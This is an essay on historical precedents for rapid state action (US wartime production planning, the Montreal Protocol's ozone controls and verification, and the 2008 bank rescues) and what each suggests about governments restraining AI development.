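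The government also paid for many of the factories. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, advanced more than $11 billion for plants, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. It kept ownership of the plants and leased them to private operators with an option to buy, so the public bore most of the loss if peace made a factory worthless. Field estimates that government-owned factories and equipment were worth about 8% as much as privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% as much in 1944. *Public Factories* (2026) traces the American tradition of government-owned arms production back to the Revolution.

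In October 1940, Congress let firms that preferred to build their own plants deduct the cost from their taxable income over five years. This was much faster than usual, and it saved firms the most while wartime taxes were high. Congress paired it with an excess profits tax to stop companies from growing rich on the war, though Duncan notes that General Motors, DuPont and other large firms found significant loopholes. Antitrust law was another obstacle, since competitors who planned their output together risked prosecution. In the oil industry, an agreement with the Justice Department allowed officials to draw up and carry out plans with committees of oil executives.

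Other instruments were compulsory. Officials gave each military contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated orders first. *War Production in 1944* lists the Second War Powers Act and the power to requisition property among the Board's legal tools. Congress revived some of these powers in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The government also seized companies, sometimes to break a strike and sometimes because management had performed badly or refused to follow union membership rules.

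So much spending would normally have raised prices sharply. Under an act of January 1942, the Office of Price Administration set maximum prices for most goods. But when the legal price is too low for supply to meet demand, shops run out and the goods go to whoever gets there first. The government therefore rationed the scarcest goods, giving each household a fixed allowance. In September 1942 it decided to ration petrol nationwide, largely to save rubber tyres, and in the spring of 1943 it added shoes, meat and processed foods.

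### When every order was urgent

The priority system broke down because officials faced no penalty for giving a contract a high rating. An official who rated every contract A-1 could never be blamed for a late one, and contractors passed the same rating on to their suppliers. An A-1 rating soon became merely a "hunting license" that let a contractor look for materials but didn't guarantee them. Officials divided A-1 into ten grades and then added ratings above it, including Groves's AA-1 rating for the bomb project.

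The armed services were ordering more than the country could make, an underlying problem that better priority ratings could not have solved. In January 1942 the War Production Board found that their programmes for the year came to about $60 billion. It thought the economy could produce $40 billion at most.

The Board had people who could check such figures. The minutes of the War Production Board's Planning Committee list the economist Robert Nathan as chairman and Simon Kuznets as head of program analysis. Kuznets had produced the first official estimates of American national income less than ten years earlier. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes how the two men challenged the military's demands by analysing GNP and the labour force. They estimated what the country could produce with everyone at work, subtracted what civilians and industry could not do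 without, and compared the remainder with the military programme. They also had to check whether there would be enough workers.

On 6 October 1942 Nathan reported that the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion, about $45 billion too much. Nathan and Kuznets objected that excessive orders not only led to missed targets but also reduced the output of things the services needed. That summer and autumn, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closed briefly when materials ran out. Some shipyards were holding steel they could not use for eighteen months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

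The report infuriated General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization. HistoryNet describes a two-week fight, after which the military conceded that its production goals should not far exceed the estimated maximum. In February 1942, the Army had planned to obtain $62 billion of supplies that year. By November it had cut the figure to $31 billion, about what it actually obtained. The economists had been somewhat too cautious, since total war production in 1942 was about 10% higher than their maximum, but they were far closer than the generals.

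A government that wants to act fast therefore needs someone who knows what is possible and whom it will believe. The feasibility dispute took place ten months after Pearl Harbor, when few people doubted the danger or the need to move quickly.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board responded by controlling steel, copper and aluminium, assuming that nobody could build much without them. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board in September 1942, designed the system and announced it that November.

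Suppose that steel mills will produce 1,000 tons in the next quarter, and four agencies, which the plan called "claimants", submit their requirements.

| Claimant | Steel requested (tons) | Steel allotted (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 500 | 400 |
| Navy | 400 | 320 |
| Merchant shipping | 250 | 200 |
| Civilian supply | 150 | 80 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,000 |

The Army wanted to build 25 tanks, each needing 20 tons of steel, but it now has enough steel for only 20, so it must revise its programme before anyone starts work. It gives its tank manufacturer allotment numbers for 400 tons, which serve as ration tickets. The manufacturer keeps some and passes the rest to the firms that make its armour plate and engines. A mill will ship steel only to a buyer who has a number. If the Army has enough copper for only 18 tanks, it cannot use 40 tons of its steel, and the Board can allot them to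 the Navy. Under the priority system, by contrast, all 1,300 tons of orders might have reached the mills with the same high rating.

The real plan started with seven claimants. Makers of standard parts for many customers applied directly to the Board. Anyone who cheated faced a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The system began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, eight months after it was announced. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect that difficulty finding staff caused the delay, since Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing. People who understood materials control and would move to Washington full-time were extremely hard to find.

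In the last quarter of 1943, the claimant agencies said they needed 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million, about 10% more than it expected the mills to produce, perhaps to keep them under pressure. But in the third quarter the agencies had passed on only 93% of their carbon steel allotments to their main contractors. People rarely leave ration tickets unused when goods are scarce, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the shortage had largely ended.

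Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production had peaked the month before, and aluminium production peaked in October. Several historians have nevertheless credited the plan with winning the production war. Annual figures seem to support them, since munitions output rose by almost 80% between 1942 and 1943, but those figures don't show how much of the increase came before the plan was compulsory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the increase may have come when it did simply because the factories took that long to build. They compare the mobilization to the gold rush of 1849, with profitable contracts drawing firms into munitions as gold drew people to California.

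Their dates make it hard to argue that this one plan was decisive. The cuts that followed the feasibility dispute also came months before the plan took effect, and may have cleared some bottlenecks. The case for a gold rush is weaker, because the government had paid for many of the factories and was buying nearly everything they made.

### What the output cost, and who deserves the credit

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, and by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. It had grown by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. This finding contrasts with the war's reputation for making American industry more efficient, although workers did get better at building particular ships and aircraft.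 Field mainly blames the sudden changes in what factories made, but also points to shortages, hoarding and stoppages.

Field uses bombers to explain how productivity could fall across the whole sector while every factory seemed to be improving. The cost of a B-24 fell as workers gained experience. The larger B-29 then cost about three times as much on average, although its cost also fell with practice. Whether productivity rose over the whole period depends on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, and there was no market to establish that. Wartime officials assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat. Robert Gordon, another economist who has studied the period, remains sceptical of Field's conclusion. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids much of the difficulty, since both were essentially peacetime economies, and that comparison also shows a decline in productivity.

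The aircraft totals still hold. The government reached them by adding workers, machines and money and by accepting a good deal of waste, which was sensible in a war for survival. Idle workers and factories had also made the early build-up easier. Rockoff (1995) argues in *From Plowshares to Swords* that unemployed resources were important before the United States entered the war and relatively unimportant afterwards. A country that started an emergency programme at full employment would have to take more of its workers from other industries from the beginning.

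Historians also disagree about who should get the credit. In business-led accounts such as the Coolidge Review's, Knudsen and other executives knew how to produce weapons in enormous quantities and needed the president to give them authority. Wilson's *Destructive Creation* attributes much of that story to wartime publicity, including a 1942 "Production for Victory" tour by the National Association of Manufacturers. Jaworski (2017), reviewing the book, finds Wilson convincing on this point. Meanwhile, companies were complaining about paperwork and the growing number of government inspectors and auditors in their plants. Small firms and subcontractors also did more than the popular account suggests.

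Duncan is less persuaded, noting that business leaders ran several of the new agencies, that large firms dominated the main contracts, and that medium-sized firms found conversion expensive. The evidence seems to support a division of labour. The government supplied money, took most of the financial risk and checked the work, while companies supplied engineers and managers whom the government could not have trained in time.

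### Why conversion was possible

The attack on Pearl Harbor made the threat clear in a way that two years of war in Europe had not. Before the attack, France had fallen, Congress had introduced conscription and Roosevelt had declared an unlimited national emergency, but consumers could still buy new cars. It is unclear what event would prompt a similar conversion in response to AI. The United States could also survive the first attack and then spend two years arming, because it had oceans on either side and allies already fighting. An irreversible loss of control over an AI system would leave no time to build up a response afterward.

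The government could identify the companies it needed. The country had about 187,000 manufacturing plants, but the hundred largest contractors received around two-thirds of the value of the main military contracts. Officials could reach most of the war economy through a few hundred firms, because those firms passed orders and allotments down to thousands of subcontractors.

Officials could easily count output, and companies that wanted payment had good reason to show inspectors their aircraft. But the totals could mislead. Nathan's committee found that factories were ahead of schedule on easy items and well behind on the harder ones that had to go with them. Officials had much more trouble getting accurate information from people who had a reason to misstate it. Military agencies routinely exaggerated how much steel they needed, even though they were on the same side as the Board and the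 country was at war. A government checking limits on AI would depend far more on information that people have a reason to misstate.

### The war economy as a model for climate policy

Climate campaigners have used this precedent for longer than writers on AI have. Korhonen and Karvinen trace explicit proposals for a wartime-style climate mobilization to 2001. Grist's *What would wartime mobilization to fight climate change look like* argued that academics had paid a lot of attention to the technology of rapid emissions cuts but too little to how a country would govern them.

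Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf imagined a sudden climate disaster that would spur governments to act, and studied how several countries had restructured their economies in the Second World War. They concluded that the wartime record offers useful ideas on finance and labour but has "severe limitations", because governments had bypassed democratic processes (Climate Emergency Declaration, *Laurence Delina*). Diesendorf added that emergency powers need the support of a large majority. A defensive war almost guarantees such support, but he thought it unlikely for climate action in countries with powerful fossil-fuel interests. He also expected those interests, along with some sincerely worried people, to push governments towards sea walls and geoengineering instead of emissions cuts.

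Rockoff later wrote his own paper on the war economy as a model for coping with climate change. He found grounds for optimism in how Americans overcame shortages of rubber, aluminium and shipping without a severe fall in living standards. But he thought the model had limited practical use because the political consensus of wartime was unusual. He has also suggested that the mobilization gave the country confidence that it could tackle big problems. Field replies that excessive confidence after 1945 may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the Vietnam War, although he too sees some hope in the precedent.

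In *Torn between war and peace*, Kester and Sovacool (2017) criticise the use of war as a model for peaceful climate action. Duncan doubts Wilson's suggestion that the Second World War holds lessons for climate change and healthcare, arguing that a peacetime government has no single overriding aim. Stine doubts the Manhattan Project as a model for energy research for much the same reason. A peacetime government that set out to restrain AI would have to deal with voters and firms that wanted the medicines, profits or military advantages that further AI development might bring.

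## The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to limit the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone there absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Every state has since ratified the treaty, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

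The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for states restraining AI, because governments told profitable companies to stop making a useful product and the companies mostly did. It is a weaker precedent for speed, because thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning and the treaty, about four times as long as the American government took to approve the atomic bomb after Einstein's letter.

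### A hypothesis and a ban on spray cans

Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and they reacted with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning circuit boards. By 1974 the world was making about 800,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types.

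In June of that year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on where all this gas would end up. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

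ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged and free to start again, so a single atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and CFC-12 about 100, so even if every CFC factory had closed in 1974, the gas already released would have kept destroying ozone for decades.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, and the forecasts changed a great deal as chemists improved their measurements. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised the figure to more than 15% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. An official who had waited for more certain forecasts could have concluded in 1984 that the problem was going away, a year before scientists discovered the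 ozone hole.

Many American consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays by 1977, when Congress empowered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that the agency could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, even without proof of damage. In March 1978 federal regulators banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all aerosols, effective at the end of that year. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

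The binding national rule thus came about four years after the warning, but it dealt with the easy part of the problem. Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and butane and similar gases did the same job for less money. Refrigerators, foam and electronics had no such ready replacement. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on those uses too, but did not pursue them under President Reagan. By the mid-1980s, growth in uses other than spray cans had brought world output back close to its 1974 peak.

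### Vienna and the ozone hole

International talks began in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) but soon stalled. The two sides each proposed a rule that would place no new burden on themselves. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC aerosols, as most of them had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it had already adopted and which left its factories plenty of room to increase output.

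In March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research and exchange information. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but it gave them a framework to which they could add a protocol with real obligations, and the delegates agreed to start work on one.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling every spring. By October 1984 ozone there was about a third lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a large drop. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

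For the next two years scientists disagreed about the cause. Some thought that chlorine from CFCs was reacting on the surfaces of icy clouds, which form only in extreme cold. Others suspected that a change in the winds was lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. Measurements from research aircraft flying out of southern Chile in August and September 1987 settled the matter. Wherever the instruments detected a lot of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above), they detected little ozone. The scientists announced their first findings on 30 September, two weeks after the delegates in Montreal had adopted the treaty.

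Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. They relied instead on models of gradual worldwide depletion. The political scientist Karen Litfin partly disagrees, arguing in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole created a sense of crisis that made precaution more acceptable, even if the delegates did not discuss it. Both can be right, and reports of the hole probably had some effect on voters or ministers. But the delegates agreed to the protocol without proof that CFCs had caused the hole.

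The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further, and the settlement put the agency on a timetable for deciding whether to do so. This added to the pressure on American companies, which faced a real prospect of new limits at home even without a treaty.

Serious bargaining over the protocol began in December 1986. The Americans proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community at first wanted little more than a freeze. The Reagan administration was divided, and in May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to regulation. Reagan sided with his negotiators in June. Three months later 24 countries and the European Community signed a compromise that required a 50% cut.

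The negotiation took nine months, counted from December 1986, which is quick for a treaty. It was quick because governments already had a framework convention, a decade of joint scientific assessments and a UN body that both sides trusted to run the talks.

### Start weak, then tighten

The 1987 treaty froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989. Parties then had to cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They also had to freeze halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. These measures would not have saved the ozone layer, since chlorine would have kept building up in the stratosphere, though more slowly.

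In March 1988 an international panel of more than a hundred scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. The parties tightened the schedule at London in 1990 and again at Copenhagen in 1992.

| Agreement | CFC limits for industrial countries | Other main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by mid-1998 | Freeze on halons |
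| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform added; fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Earlier halon phase-out; HCFCs and methyl bromide added; permanent non-compliance procedure |

The parties could move this fast because the treaty lets them speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every party without a new round of ratification. They try to reach consensus on an adjustment, but can otherwise adopt it by a qualified majority vote. A government that joined in 1988 had in effect agreed in advance to accept stricter limits on CFCs if the scientific findings got worse. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

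The shock of the ozone hole probably did more to strengthen the Montreal Protocol than to create it. By the time scientists had explained the hole, governments already had a rule in force that they could tighten.

### How parties measure their consumption

Officials cannot follow every refrigerator and spray can, so the treaty defines consumption in terms of what factories make and what crosses the border:

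Consumption = production + imports − exports

A tonne of one chemical can destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another, so each party multiplies its tonnage of each substance by the substance's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which measures how much ozone it destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11. The treaty gives CFC-11 and CFC-12 a value of 1.0, CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon-1301 a value of 10.

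Suppose that an invented industrial country had these figures, in tonnes, for 1986:

| Substance | Production | Imports | Exports | Net amount | ODP | Weighted amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-11 | 600 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 |
| CFC-12 | 800 | 50 | 250 | 600 | 1.0 | 600 |
| CFC-113 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Total | 1,400 | 400 | 450 | 1,350 | | 1,300 |

The country's baseline is 1,300 weighted tonnes, and the 50% cut would lower its limit to 650. The limit applies to the five CFCs as a group. If the country's electronics industry cannot do without CFC-113, the government can keep that use at 200 weighted tonnes and cut the other two it uses from a combined 1,100 to 450. A separate limit on production would hold its factories to 700 weighted tonnes, plus a small allowance for supplying developing countries.

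The formula excludes chemicals that parties destroy and "feedstocks", which manufacturers use up in making other chemicals. It also measures supply rather than emissions, which do the harm. The CFC-11 in a foam panel, for example, counts in the year a factory makes the chemical but may leak out forty years later.

### Trade limits, grace periods and money

A country that stayed outside the treaty could have attracted CFC factories from countries that joined. The treaty therefore barred parties from importing the controlled substances from non-parties, starting in 1990, and later from exporting to them. The ban also extended to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The consumption formula reinforced the ban, because from 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. If the invented country had sent 100 tonnes of its CFC-12 to a non-party,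 its consumption would have been 1,400 weighted tonnes. Non-parties could avoid these restrictions by showing that they were keeping to the treaty's limits.

Developing countries had released very small amounts of CFCs and did not want to pay to fix the problem. The treaty gave those whose annual use was below 0.3 kg per person ten extra years to meet each target, but this did not satisfy China or India. Many people in both countries did not yet own refrigerators, and either country could have undone much of the treaty's benefit by making CFCs for new ones.

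In London in 1990, the industrial countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to a substitute. If a new refrigerator line costs $3 million with CFCs and $4 million without, the Fund can cover the $1 million difference. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* explains that donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's Executive Committee, and that four international agencies carry out most of the work: the UN Environment Programme, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs by 2010.

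### Reporting and non-compliance

Every party must send the treaty's secretariat its production, import and export figures each year. If a party's figures exceed its limit, the case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Another party or the secretariat can also refer a case, and several governments have reported themselves because the usual outcome is a plan and some help. The committee agrees a timetable with the government and recommends a decision to the annual meeting of the parties. That meeting can offer assistance, issue a warning or suspend privileges under the treaty, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

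Russia was the most serious early case of noncompliance. In 1995 it admitted it would miss the 1996 deadline, since its economy had collapsed and its factories were still making CFCs. The parties restricted its exports and made international aid conditional on better data and a plan for phasing out CFCs. Russia closed its last CFC plants at the end of 2000, with foreign donors paying part of the cost.

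The procedure is still in routine use. At their November 2025 meeting, the parties adopted all nine decisions the committee had put to them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

### DuPont's change of position

Governments had few companies to deal with. Five American firms made CFCs in the mid-1980s, and a handful of European and Japanese companies made most of the rest of the non-communist world's supply. DuPont alone had about a quarter of the world market.

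DuPont had fought regulation for a decade. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, then disputed the evidence. In 1980 it helped to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that opposed further limits. But in September 1986 the Alliance came out in favour of international limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont endorsed limits too. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in output. The scientific panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

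One popular explanation is that DuPont had found profitable substitutes for CFCs and wanted a treaty that would force customers to buy them. Some European officials suspected this at the time. The company did stand to gain, because CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins and DuPont had more money for research than most of its competitors.

The dates better fit the explanation that the threat of regulation drove DuPont's search for substitutes. The company had wound down the search around 1980, when the threat receded, and resumed it in 1986, when the threat returned. Chemists already knew of the likeliest replacements, including HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine. Companies expected it to cost several times as much as CFC-12, so nobody would have bought it while CFC-12 was legal. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson rejects the claim that DuPont had a substitute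 ready. Because the EPA was under a legal timetable, American producers also had reason to want a treaty that would bind their European rivals.

The two explanations overlap, since the prospect of rules created the market, which in turn made the rules tolerable. DuPont acted after it came to expect regulation, so its example gives little support to the hope that companies will restrain themselves voluntarily. It also had little to lose, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. A frontier AI developer asked to stop training its best models would give up most of its business.

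Once the limits were certain, the cost of meeting them fell faster than most people had predicted. Electronics firms had described CFC-113 as essential for cleaning circuit boards, but several found that they could use water or citrus-based solvents instead, or solder the boards in a way that left nothing to clean.

### Why the United States agreed

The EPA estimated that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer among Americans then living or born before 2075, and more than 3 million deaths. It also compared the costs and benefits of the 50% cut. The economist Scott Barrett sets out the comparison in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), in billions of 1985 dollars:

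| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States makes the same cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

Nearly all the benefit is the value that the EPA placed on avoided deaths, many of them in the distant future. The totals therefore depend heavily on the value assigned to a life and on the discount rate for lives saved a century from now. The conclusion that benefits exceed costs is much less sensitive to these choices. If the agency had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty, they would still have been about $72 billion for the treaty and $27 billion for acting alone, against $21 billion in costs.

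On the figures in the second row of the table, the United States would have gained by cutting its own CFCs even if no other country had joined. This is unusual, because in most problems of this kind each country would like the others to act while it does nothing, which has been a persistent obstacle to the climate treaties. The United States did not need to trust other governments before taking the first step, although it had a great deal to gain by persuading them to follow.

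Some countries were not in that position, and Barrett argues that they joined anyway because of the treaty's trade restrictions. For example, a small country might save $10 million a year by continuing to use CFCs and sell $30 million worth of refrigerators abroad. If treaty members buy a tenth of those refrigerators, staying out costs the country $3 million in lost sales, so it does better outside. If they buy nine-tenths, staying out costs it $27 million, so it does better to join. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the next, and past a certain point every country wants to join. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992 partly because of the trade rules.

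Barrett adds that the threat was believable because the members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without a ban, they would have lost factories to countries outside the treaty, and their own cuts would have been partly wasted. To avoid starting with too few members, the treaty also could not take effect until ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It met these conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

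The trade rules penalized poor countries for staying out of the protocol, and the Fund helped them pay to comply. Barrett considers the money important for fairness as well as for cost, since threats alone against poor countries that had done little to cause the problem would have looked unjust and been harder to sustain.

### The CFC-11 test

By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses, and all reported that they had. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 in the air was declining only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the rise, so they concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. The measurements suggested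 that the source was in eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organization, then telephoned and visited Chinese foam manufacturers. Most of those it reached said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source with readings from monitoring stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blew from eastern China, the instruments recorded spikes of CFC-11. The researchers ran weather models backwards to work out where each parcel of air had been and how much gas it had picked up. Emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which explained 40% to 60% of the global rise.

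Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Two papers published in *Nature* in February 2021 reported that global emissions had fallen by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise, and that eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall.

Verification succeeded here because the gas escapes, spreads and stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect cheating without entering a factory or trusting any government's figures. AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air. The scientists were also lucky that the two stations lay downwind of the source. Large parts of the world had no station close enough to do the same, and nobody has firmly located the rest of the increase. The problem did not appear in the official reports at all, and the first paper on the extra emissions came out about six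 years after they began. The response after that took little more than a year.

KT Press reports that a gap between measured and reported emissions has since also turned up for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. The gap was among the more contentious issues at the parties' 2025 meeting, according to the research institute IISD.

### The recovery so far

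Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 edition of the scientific assessment that WMO and UNEP sponsor every four years, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats them. The scientific panel has released the executive summary of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and NOAA lists 31 December 2026 as the full report's submission date.

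The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single season to prove anything. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, with a maximum ozone shortfall over 25% smaller than the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, helped produce the largest hole in a decade, which peaked at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. According to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), it would have been 1–2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 level. The scientists quoted in the article still expect a recovery by the 2070s.

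The exclusion of feedstocks has left a larger gap in the rules than negotiators expected. They assumed that only about 0.5% of these chemicals escaped and that factories would need less of them over time. An April 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that their use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by about seven years. The parties discussed feedstocks in 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

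Governments have been more willing to regulate new chemicals. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to cut their use of HFCs by 80% by 2047. Chatham House notes that an American-led draft had been ready for years before it was politically possible to pass it.

Paying for the transition has become harder. The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the EIA estimated that the next three years would require between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million. That is 28% less than in the previous period.

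## The financial rescues of 2008–2009

In the autumn of 2008 many of the largest banks in the United States and Europe were close to failing at the same time. Governments made most of the big decisions about rescuing them within about six weeks, and Congress turned a request for $700 billion into law in thirteen days. Rules meant to prevent a repeat took much longer, and American officials were still finishing some of them in December 2026.

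### How the run worked

The lenders who withdrew their money in 2007 and 2008 were mostly professionals, such as money-market funds, rather than ordinary bank depositors. They lent to investment banks overnight, with bonds as security, and could refuse to renew the loans the next morning.

Suppose an investment bank owns $100 billion of mortgage bonds, bought with $95 billion of borrowed money and $5 billion of its own. Its lenders become nervous and want the bank to cover 10% of the bonds' value itself. The bank's $5 billion now supports only $50 billion of bonds, so it has to sell half of what it owns. If other banks are selling similar bonds, the price drops. A 5% fall before the bank has sold any would wipe out its $5 billion, so nervous lenders can cause a solvent bank to fail.

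A central bank can stop forced sales of bonds by lending against them. But a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts needs new capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) rather than a loan. A government guarantee assures creditors that they will be repaid, so they have no reason to withdraw their money. The guarantee may cost nothing if creditors believe it, but a great deal if the bank fails anyway.

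European banks had a further problem, because they had borrowed dollars to buy American mortgage bonds and their own central banks could not create dollars. The Federal Reserve supplied dollars to those central banks through swap lines. It might give the European Central Bank $14 billion for €10 billion, and the European Central Bank would lend the dollars to a German bank for three months. The two central banks would then exchange the same sums back, and the European Central Bank would pay the Fed interest. The Fed took no risk on the exchange rate or on the German bank. The first lines opened in December 2007. They eventually covered 14 central banks, and the amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008.

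### From Bear Stearns to AIG

The trouble started on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American subprime mortgage debt (Money and Banking, *Financial Crisis*, 2018). Hennessey and Lazear (2013), who had been economic advisers to President George W. Bush, date the panic from September 2008. Officials thus had thirteen months between the first serious sign of trouble and the panic.

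Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big investment banks, lost its funding within a few days in March 2008. On Friday 14 March the Fed lent it $12.9 billion to get it through the weekend. Two senior people at the New York Fed opposed the loan, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. On Sunday JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm, after the Fed promised $28.82 billion to finance a company that would take about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that JPMorgan would absorb the first $1.15 billion of any losses and the Fed the rest. The Fed also began offering overnight loans to other bond dealers and put staff into the investment banks to monitor them daily, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010).

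The government next rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies created by Congress but owned by private shareholders. Together they held or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages. In July Congress gave the Treasury practically unlimited power to support them, which Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said he hoped never to use. On 7 September the government took control of both, and the Treasury promised each up to $100 billion.

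Officials spent the following weekend looking for a buyer for Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with more than $600 billion in debts. Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch instead. Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's business, and the British regulator would not waive that requirement. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September.

On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG and took a claim to nearly 80% of the company. AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not produce the cash its customers demanded as prices fell. By late October the Fed had raised the limit on its lending to AIG to $122.8 billion.

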